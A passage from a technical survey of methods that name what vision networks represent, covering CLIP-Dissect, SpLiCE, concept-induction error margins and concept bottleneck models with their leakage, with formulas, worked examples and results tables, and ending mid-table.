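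The formulas also describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, because the threshold discards the rest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue that this makes the explanations incomplete. Their method groups a unit's activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaced the human outlines with outlines drawn by a model. Users can add or remove labels after seeing the first results, and the model redraws only the affected outlines.

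### Matching units to words

Broden's list is hard to extend because marking regions by hand takes a lot of work. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this step by using CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared space where matching pairs are close together. The method takes any list of words and any set of unlabelled pictures. It uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each picture, and records each unit's average activation on each picture. It then gives each unit the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

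How one measures the match makes a large difference. On units whose correct names were known, plain cosine similarity picked the right name 15.9% of the time, while Oikarinen and Weng's preferred measure picked it 95% of the time. In its simpler form, this measure is

$$\log p(t\mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $t$ is a word and $B_k$ is the set of pictures that activate unit $k$ most. The first term is high if the word fits all of these pictures. The second lowers the score of words that would fit the top pictures of many units, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it does so. The preferred version uses each unit's top 100 pictures and gives slightly more weight to those with higher activations.

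Each unit in the network's output layer stands for one class, so its correct name is known, and this makes it possible to measure how changing the knowledge set affects the answers. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Oikarinen and Weng compared each chosen word with the true class name, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical names. With ImageNet pictures and Broden's labels as the word list, the average was 0.42. A list of 3,000 common English words did no better. A list of 20,000 reached 0.53, and the class names themselves reached 0.97. The network was the same throughout, so the differences came from the list. A longer list helped only when it contained better words for these units.

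The similarity also depended on the choice of pictures. With the list of 20,000 words, it was 0.53 using ImageNet pictures, 0.39 using Broden's, and 0.37 using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things.

CLIP-Dissect also did better than Network Dissection when both had the right answer on their list. For the 267 scene classes that are also Broden labels, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the output units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, so both often missed the correct name even though it was available. Oikarinen and Weng say the task should favour Network Dissection, which uses Broden's human labels to choose its answers. But an output unit gives one number per picture, so Network Dissection can't benefit from comparing locations.

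CLIP-Dissect can assign a name that none of its pictures illustrate. Using pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it correctly named 46 of 118 units for dog breeds and 22 of 59 for bird species. It identified units for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection would score zero here, because no region has the label. But these names depend on CLIP's associations between words and pictures, which can be misleading. In early layers, CLIP-Dissect gave the name "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. Human annotators also made the second mistake.

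Hidden units have no known correct names to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people whether the chosen word matched the ten pictures that activated a unit most. In their first study, the words were a good match for about 65% of 500 randomly chosen units. In a larger one, raters gave the words an average of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they also gave random words 2.61, which suggests they were somewhat lenient. Both studies tested only the strongest responses, and pictures further down, in the top 1% and 5% of a unit's activations, often showed things only loosely related to its name.

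Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20 to 30% of units have no simple description. They got this figure by choosing a match-score cut-off above which units had an average human rating of 0.75, where 1 means that the word fits. Units below the cut-off still averaged 0.53, so the share of "uninterpretable" units depends partly on the cut-off chosen. A richer vocabulary might also reduce that share.

### A hierarchy of classes, and false alarms

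In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of common words is too coarse for specialised fields such as gene studies or medical diagnosis, and doesn't record how the words relate to one another. They replace it with a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, and choose names by Concept Induction. This technique from formal logic searches the hierarchy for a class description that covers one group of examples and excludes another. To name a unit, the first group can be pictures that activate it and the second can be pictures that don't.

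Dalal and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies scenes. They report that the resulting names are competitive with those from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, a 2023 language model they prompted to suggest names. The main attraction of Concept Induction is that people can follow the reasoning behind a name, whereas CLIP and GPT-4 are networks that nobody can read directly. But in a study, human raters found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those from Concept Induction, and explanations written by people were better than either.

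A name chosen from 2 million candidates can easily match a unit by chance, so it needs checking on new pictures. Pictures of the named thing should activate the unit, and pictures of other things should not. Dalal and colleagues say that earlier work concentrated on the first condition. A unit named "sky" may respond to almost every picture of the sky, but it is a poor indicator of sky if it also responds to rivers and skyscrapers.

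Suppose the unit is active for 90% of pictures with sky and 30% of pictures without it, and one picture in ten has sky. Among 1,000 pictures, it would be active for 90 with sky and 270 without. So when the unit is active, the chance that the picture has sky is only 25%. Dalal and colleagues attach a figure of this kind, which they call an error margin, to each unit's name so that users can see how far to trust it. They validated the margins with data from a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Such figures still depend on how common the named feature is in the pictures. If half the pictures had sky, the chance in this example would be 75%.

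The opposite check can also fail. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a pet-detecting unit shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the first three. Measuring only how often the name applies when the unit is active gives "pet" and "animal" perfect scores. Measuring only how often the unit is active when the name applies gives "pet" and "dog" perfect scores. Overlap scores avoid both mistakes, giving 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". The paper finds that researchers use many different measures, often without justifying the choice, and proposes two minimum tests for any measure, one with missing labels and one with extra labels.

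### Same network, different pictures

Even with a sound measure, a unit's name can change when the labelled pictures change. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained on Places, once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures), both of which are part of Broden. Of the 123 units that passed the cut-off both times, 60 got very different names according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One unit was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another was "tent" with ADE20k, with a score of 0.042, and "bus" with Pascal, with a score of 0.279.

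A unit that responds to both horses and pool tables could explain such a result. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is rarely the reason, because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both names. But a score can also be low because the named thing is rare in the pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. If they fill a tenth of each picture they appear in, they cover 1.2% of Pascal's pixels and 0.05% of ADE20k's. Since a unit is active at 0.5% of positions, its score for "dog" can reach about 0.42 with Pascal but only 0.1 with ADE20k. More than 7 of the units could therefore respond to both things.

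Concept vectors were just as sensitive. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 32 named features, once on each collection. The probes worked reasonably well on their own collection, but the average cosine between the two vectors for the same feature was only 0.078, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine about 0.04 above or below zero, so the two vectors for a feature were little more alike than random ones. The direction that best separates the examples can differ between collections even when the feature has the same name.

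Explanations of whole predictions also changed with the dataset. The features that best predicted the network's answer "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Pascal's features for "corn field" included dogs. Pascal's pictures of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how much of the network's behaviour each collection could explain at best. For each collection, they used only its pictures to retrain the network's last layer to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer could use everything in the activations, not just named features, but it matched the original predictions only 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation restricted to labelled features would be unlikely to do better. They recommend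 choosing pictures similar to the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large labelled collections exist.

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets, showers and bathtubs makes sense only if the network can recognise those things. Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked this, by training linear models to predict Broden's labels from the activations of a standard image network. They scored the models with a version of average precision that runs from 0 to 100%. The median was 7.6% for Broden's labels, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. In one explanation of "bathroom", the five features that contributed most were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The network may therefore be recognising bathrooms in some other way that correlates with toilets and showers.

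Guan and colleagues (2024), whose work Dalal and colleagues review, judge whether the concepts in an explanation are complete by using the core concepts of the scene from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. This could reveal an obvious omission, such as a list for explaining "bedroom" that has no entry for beds. It is less likely to reveal that a list lacks a concept like the vertical rails, which the network represented but few people would think to include.

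Longer lists also make explanations harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people on Mechanical Turk to identify features in pictures and predict which of four scenes the network would choose. Participants recognised 72% of the features present when they had 8 to check, but only 57% when they had 32. Most preferred explanations with 8 to 32 features, far fewer than Broden contains. With 8 features, the predictions based on their answers were right 65% of the time. Participants who saw only example pictures for each scene, with no named features, were right 60% of the time.

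## SpLiCE: describing an image embedding as a short list of words

SpLiCE describes a network's whole activation for a picture as a weighted list of words, usually 5 to 20, whereas Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect name individual units. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) introduced the method for CLIP, the model that CLIP-Dissect uses to match words to pictures.

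### Pictures and texts in one space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that output vectors of the same length, called embeddings. In the version that Bhalla and colleagues mainly used, an embedding has 512 numbers. CLIP is trained on pictures from the web and their captions. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, as measured by cosine similarity. CLIP can then classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. To do this, one encodes texts such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

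The text encoder also supplies a concept vector for any word, so collecting example images is unnecessary. These vectors can also describe other image networks. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) learns a linear map from another network's embeddings into CLIP's space and interprets them there using the concept vectors.

Describing a picture as a sum of words assumes that CLIP's embedding of a combination is close to a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the embedding of the result with a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The average weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, so the fitted embedding was close to the average of the two. But the cosine between the fitted and actual embeddings was only about 0.76, which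 leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. For two texts joined together, the cosine was 0.88.

### The vocabulary and the regression

Bhalla and colleagues took their words from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures used to train many versions of CLIP. They discarded sexually explicit and other unsafe samples and counted the most frequent words and two-word phrases. They then dropped entries whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another entry's, and phrases whose embedding was nearly the average of their two words' embeddings. The final vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 phrases, such as "birthday party".

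Picture embeddings lie in one cone and text embeddings in another. Two random pictures have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, as do two random captions, but the average between a picture and a caption is near zero. SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting the average picture embedding from each picture and the average word embedding from each word, then rescaling every vector to length 1. To see what the subtraction removes, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average picture embedding and got the words "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly concern photographs in general.

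Let $z$ be the centred picture embedding and let the columns of $C$ be the centred word embeddings. SpLiCE chooses the weights $w$ by solving

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

With 15,000 words in 512 dimensions, ordinary joint regression has no unique answer. The second term narrows the choice by favoring small weights, most of them zero. Values of $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3 gave lists of 5 to 20 words.

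The weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" doesn't describe anything. CLIP also doesn't place opposites in opposite directions. After centring, the average cosine similarity was 0.14 between antonyms and 0.61 between a word and the same word preceded by "not".

### One picture worked through

ImageNet has a class for the curly-coated retriever, a black retriever with fur like a poodle's. When Bhalla and colleagues combined the word lists for the pictures in this class, they got a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The breed's name is too long for the vocabulary. The following calculation uses these terms, with invented cosines, to describe a photograph of the breed.

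Suppose the centred photograph has a cosine of 0.50 with "retriever dog" and 0.45 with each of "poodle", "black dog" and "dog". The first three words have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, and "dog" has 0.7 with each of them. Let $\lambda = 0.2$. At the solution, the inner product between a word and the remainder $z - Cw$ equals $\lambda$ if the word has a positive weight, and is at most $\lambda$ if its weight is zero. For the first three words this gives

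$$\begin{aligned} w_{\text{retriever}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{poodle}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{black}} &= 0.50 - 0.20,\\ 0.5\,w_{\text{retriever}} + w_{\text{poodle}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{black}} &= 0.45 - 0.20,\\ 0.5\,w_{\text{retriever}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{poodle}} + w_{\text{black}} &= 0.45 - 0.20. \end{aligned}$$

The weights are 0.2 for "retriever dog" and 0.1 each for "poodle" and "black dog". For "dog", the inner product with the remainder is $0.45 - 0.7(0.4) = 0.17$, which is below 0.2, so its weight is zero. "Dog" is as close to the photograph as "poodle" is, but the other words already account for most of that similarity. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the picture lacks what the word names.

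Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate the lists, and they suggest a similar reason. "Lemon" already implies "yellow" and "fruit", so a short list leaves them out.

### How much the words preserve

To test the lists, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt each embedding from its words and used the result for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 words per picture, accuracy fell from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007 and from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, both collections of photographs. On two other collections, it fell by at most one percentage point. With 512 words, too many for a short list, the rebuilt embeddings matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

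Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. In their comparison, ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.9% with the original embeddings to 42.9% with SpLiCE's. On the Flickr30k collection, the right caption ranked first for 67% of pictures with the original embeddings and 36% with SpLiCE's. They propose a competing method, GRACE, which learns word weights that preserve the similarities between pictures instead of copying each embedding. GRACE's ImageNet accuracy was 48.0%, also well below that of the original embeddings.

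Bhalla and colleagues found that the rebuilt embeddings weren't close copies of the originals. The cosine similarity between the two was often no higher than with 15,000 random directions in place of the words, although the words did far better at classification. They conclude that the words capture the meaning in an embedding and leave out the rest, such as incidental details of lighting and camera position.

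The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Zero-shot classification compares an image with text embeddings, so it favours a reconstruction made of text embeddings. The residual can also contain meaning that no word in the vocabulary expresses. This happens with ImageNet, where many classes are species or breeds with long names, such as "American Staffordshire terrier". Accuracy rose substantially when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary.

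The lists keep much of what people notice. Peirone and colleagues used a newer model of the same type as CLIP to score the similarity of pairs of videos, then compared the scores with human judgements. Scores based on SpLiCE's weights had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the judgements, compared with 0.52 for scores based on comparing each video's full embedding with the other video's caption.

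### Finding unwanted correlations

Combining the word lists for a whole class gives a quick summary of a dataset. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". The only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the 600 pictures in the "woman" class and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed. SpLiCE revealed this bias without clothing labels and without anyone having to suspect it in advance.

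Such findings need checking against the pictures, because a word may come from CLIP's associations rather than from what the pictures show. "Lilac flowers" was a prominent concept for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation pictures included purple flowers. But "doll" was the seventh most common concept for "kimono", although every picture showed a real person.

One can also test a classifier that uses the word weights by removing words. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero cut zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. A linear probe that associated land birds with land backgrounds correctly classified only 48% of water birds pictured on land. Removing "bamboo", "forest" and similar words raised this to 60%. Accuracy for land birds on land was still 97%, so the weights of other words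 may have carried information about the background. These edits change classifiers built on SpLiCE's output and don't show how CLIP computes an embedding.

### What captions seldom mention

A vocabulary of frequent caption words covers what people tend to write under pictures. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) measured how often LAION-400M's captions mention different kinds of concepts. On average, an object concept appeared in 1.63% of captions and a colour in 2.16%, but a post-processing concept appeared in only 0.0118%. Two CLIP models also made systematic errors among the rarely mentioned concepts, though some of these concepts may be harder to see.

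When a word is missing from the vocabulary, its close neighbours can receive weight in its place. Suppose someone adds "curly-coated retriever", which has a cosine of 0.7 with the photograph and 0.65 with each of the other four words. Its weight is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. The inner product with the remainder is then 0.175 for "retriever dog" and 0.125 for the others, all below 0.2, so "curly-coated retriever" is the only word left on the list. The weight of "poodle" falls from 0.1 to zero, although the photograph is the same, because its earlier weight came from the missing name, as in the arithmetic of omitted features.

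Content with no close neighbour in the vocabulary distorts the list differently. Suppose the photograph also has an unusual visual effect whose direction is at right angles to every word's, and this effect makes up half of the embedding's squared length. Because SpLiCE rescales embeddings to length 1, the photograph's cosine with each word shrinks by a factor of 0.71. Solving the equations again gives weights of 0.11 for "retriever dog" and 0.04 each for "poodle" and "black dog". The effect gets no word of its own and only lowers the weights of the dog words. A slightly higher $\lambda$ would remove "poodle" and "black dog" from the list.

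Adding words helps only if the text encoder has learned to tell them apart. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of CLIP's training, all concepts absent from the captions end up with the same text embedding. This is an extreme case, because a real text encoder can represent an unfamiliar phrase using the familiar words in it. But *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites evidence that CLIP retrieves concepts less accurately when they are rare in its training data, so words too rare for SpLiCE's list probably also have poorer concept vectors.

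SpLiCE's vocabulary deliberately excludes unsafe content. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) criticises this because CLIP represents nudity and violence. For images of partially undressed women in CIFAR-100, SpLiCE must assign weight to permitted words such as "bra" or leave that part of the embedding in the residual.

Bhalla and colleagues compared vocabularies on CIFAR-100. A list of 10,000 words from MSCOCO, a much smaller set of captioned photographs than LAION, did almost exactly as well as 10,000 words from LAION. Halving either list reduced zero-shot accuracy. A list written by a language model for earlier work did significantly worse at both classification and reconstruction. CIFAR-100's classes are mostly common things with common names, so the choice of caption source may still matter for unusual content.

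Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE with two vocabularies, one from LAION captions and one from machine-written captions of ImageNet pictures. The choice changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less on ImageNet and on pictures of food. But on pictures of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy was 32.1% with the ImageNet words and 25.1% with the LAION words, while CLIP's own embeddings reached 63.4%. The researchers describe GRACE as robust to the choice of vocabulary, which fits the other results better than the flower results.

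Merging words can also make a vocabulary describe videos less well, even when retrieval accuracy barely changes. Peirone and colleagues compared a list of 2,139 verbs and nouns with a 700-word version in which "brush", "dust", "mop" and "scrub" all became "clean". With the shorter list, the correlation with human judgements of similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.51, but accuracy at retrieval (matching videos to texts) fell by less than a percentage point.

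An alternative is to learn the features before naming them. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a CLIP model whose features are sparse from the start, then names each feature after the words, from a list of 98,619, that activate it most. A feature stays in the model even if no word fits it.

### Names for an ordinary classifier

SpLiCE needs activations that share a space with words, and an ordinary image classifier doesn't produce them. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition for such classifiers. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate vocabulary for each class. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, generates 25 short visual concepts per class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. Filters then remove the class name, general words such as "object", and near-duplicates.

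CLIP then estimates where each concept appears. The method draws a small red circle at one point of a grid on the picture, encodes the marked picture, and takes its cosine with a text such as "a photo of pointy ears". Repeating this for every grid point and concept gives a matrix $S$, with a row for each location and a column for each concept. If $A$ contains the classifier's activations at the same locations, the method finds the non-negative matrix $W$ that minimises

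$$\tfrac12\lVert A - SW^\top\rVert^2 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector in the classifier's own activation space. For a new picture, the method keeps $W$ fixed and calculates the concept scores from the classifier's activations, without CLIP.

Akash and colleagues compared it with FACE, CRAFT and ICE, which learn both matrices and so produce unnamed factors. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts are added back to the activation, and the deletion score measures how much it degrades as they are removed. Higher is better for both.

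| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places insertion | Places deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

FACE had the best deletion scores. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can use any direction that affects the decision, including directions nobody can interpret. Language-Anchored Decomposition has no unnamed factors, so its explanation leaves out the residual, which is whatever its concepts can't reproduce. They consider this loss acceptable in exchange for named concepts. Using more concepts recovers some of it. The ImageNet deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.953 with 50, but 100 concepts added almost nothing more.

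Leakage can occur even when the names are fixed. The regression assigns to "pointy ears" whatever in the activations varies with the map for pointy ears. If the classifier responds to something unnamed that usually appears near pointy ears, that becomes part of the concept vector, and deleting "pointy ears" deletes it too. A high deletion score shows that the direction matters, but the name may describe only part of what the direction represents.

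When Akash and colleagues also learned the location scores instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions the classifier uses. A comparison with wrong words would test whether the effect depends on the words' meaning or only on having fixed maps.

A vocabulary written for one class may also omit what an auditor needs to find. SpLiCE could return "swimwear" for "woman" because its word list wasn't specific to that class. A language model's list of a woman's visual attributes might not include "swimwear", although the prompts cover context as well as parts.

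Results on medical images were mixed. For photographs of the retina, the deletion score was 0.954, against 0.863 for FACE. For skin lesions it was only 0.418, though this was still the best of the methods tested. Concepts such as "irregular shape" marked the edge of a mole but left out its pigmented centre, where much of the diagnostic evidence lies. Removing these concepts changed the prediction little because the classifier could still use the centre.

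The method also had trouble with a vision transformer, an image network that divides a picture into patches and exchanges information between them. The rebuilt activations gave the original prediction 98% of the time, but the map for an elephant's "large ears" covered its whole head. The deletion score was 0.02, but the network makes its prediction from a separate summary vector that the deletion left intact, so the score doesn't prove that the concepts were irrelevant.

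## Concept bottleneck models: what a network does when the list of concepts is too short

SpLiCE and Language-Anchored Decomposition describe an already trained network in words. A concept bottleneck model has the names built in, because it predicts the answer only from its scores for a fixed list of named features, or concepts. Pathway-shaped networks such as P-NET also fix the names in advance, but through the connections between their units.

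A concept bottleneck model often loses little accuracy when its list of concepts is too short, because its named units also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. This is called leakage, and it makes the gap in the list harder to notice, since a larger drop in accuracy would reveal it.

### Knees and birds

Earlier systems for recognising faces and animals worked this way too, until ordinary neural networks overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with a simple recipe for converting an ordinary network. One resizes a layer so that it has one unit per concept, then adds a training term that pulls each unit towards its label. If $g$ turns an input $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into an answer, joint training minimises

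$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s scores. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives $g$'s scores only once the network is in use.

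Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. The other was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lists bird concepts such as a spatulate bill, a rufous crown and a multi-coloured tail.

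According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), the original bird dataset has 312 attributes, and one annotator labelled each photograph and noted which attributes were visible. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes and gave every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote within that species. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in a photograph where its wings are out of view.

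| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified | Error in knee concepts | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes. The bottleneck did not increase prediction error on knees, but increased it by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on birds. It also made the concepts much easier to read from the network, though a 3.1% error rate across 112 attributes still means about 3.5 mistakes per bird.

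A person can correct such mistakes while the network is in use. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray, she can overwrite that score, and $f$ recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the true labels. Correcting two knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only for visible parts. They had to correct several such groups to get a large gain, and the jointly trained model did not improve.

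When Koh and colleagues trained a knee model jointly with a low $\lambda$ of 0.01, replacing its concept scores with the true values unexpectedly made its grades slightly worse. The second half of the network must have been using information in the scores other than whether the concepts were present.

### What else a score can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a probability given to two decimal places can carry more than six, because it can take about a hundred values. Two such probabilities have enough combinations to identify each of 200 species.

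*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example of leakage with two concepts, "fur" and "tail", and two classes, cat and dog. Both animals have both features, so the concepts can't separate them. But $g$ can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and $f$ can learn to tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

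An example with invented scores shows why joint training rewards this coding. Suppose a $g$ without the code gives 0.99 to both features, while a $g$ with the code gives 0.99 to one and 0.97 to the other. With the usual logarithmic loss, the lower score adds $\ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.02$, which shrinks to 0.0002 when weighted by $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds. If cats and dogs are equally common, the code can reduce the loss of $f$ from $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the loss from guessing, to almost zero. Rounding the scores to yes or no would destroy the code, since all of them round to yes.

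Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a sequential model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no fours or fives, so the true concept labels were "no" for every picture and could give only 50% accuracy. The model reached 69%, although $g$ had learned its concepts without any information about the task. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also reflects how the picture differs from a four. These scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the pictures, and that direction alone predicted odd or even correctly 86% of the time.

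*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the test with artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the answer. Models were highly accurate when they received graded scores, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they received yes-or-no values.

Mahinpei and colleagues also studied a coverage gap directly, using the task of deciding whether at least two of three independently generated numbers were positive. The bottleneck had only two units, trained on the signs of the first two numbers. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A network given the true signs reached this accuracy, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck had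 an accuracy above 90% and an AUC of 0.999.

Each of the two units predicted the sign of its own number almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but also carried information about the missing concept. Each predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5. Checking the accuracy of the named concepts would have revealed very little of this. Adding a third, unlabelled unit didn't solve the problem, because that unit didn't consistently learn the missing concept and the named units still carried information about it.

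In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models on real data, using one concept at a time. For comparison, they predicted the grade from each concept's true value.

| Input to the final prediction | Range of errors over the ten concepts | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model's score | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model's score | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
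| Independent model's score | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

In the most striking case, the tenth concept's true value predicts the grade with an error of 0.80, but a joint model whose only unit had that concept's name reached an error of 0.44, as low as that of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network with no bottleneck. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the joint model has no real bottleneck, and regard the sequential model as close to the true values. But the sequential model's score predicted the grade better than the true value did for nine of the ten concepts, and equally well for the other. This fits the smaller leak that Mahinpei and colleagues found without joint training.

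Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept's score. The "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg colour" score didn't depend on the legs, even in the independent model. They caution that such maps may not suit bottleneck models. Another possible explanation is that the majority vote gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a network that recognises the species can fill in all 112 attributes without using the wing.

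### The completeness score

Accuracy alone can't show whether a list is long enough, but researchers can measure how much of a network's performance the list accounts for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for networks that somebody has already trained. It asks how well the rest of the network can do if it receives only the concept scores in place of the full activation:

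$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $v_c(x)$ holds the projection scores on the concept vectors, with low scores set to zero. The function $g$ is now a small network that turns these scores back into an activation, and "sup" means that we take the best such $g$. The whole original network is $f$, its remaining layers are $h$, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If a network is right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, and 80% of the time when it has only the concept scores, the completeness of the concepts is $(0.8-0.5)/(0.9-0.5) = 0.75$.

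Completeness is scored for a whole set of concepts, and leaving out one concept can reduce the score to zero. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose answer depends on whether an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no features are present. Predicting the answer from all but one of the features is no better than guessing, so $m-1$ of the features have a completeness of 0 and all $m$ have a completeness of 1.

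A high completeness score doesn't show that the names are right, because the names don't appear in the formula. Swapping the labels "bone spur" and "calcification" would leave $\eta$ unchanged. Yeh and colleagues used the score to find four directions in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, which together reached a completeness of 0.97. Two directions respond to criticism and one to adjectives such as "excellent". The most frequent words for the fourth include "movies", "like" and "see", and they suggest only that it seems to concern the plot. They note that if a set is nearly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain.

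Leakage can also raise completeness. In another experiment on telling odd digits from even, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones. Each concept divided the space of digit pictures with a random flat boundary, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from graded scores |
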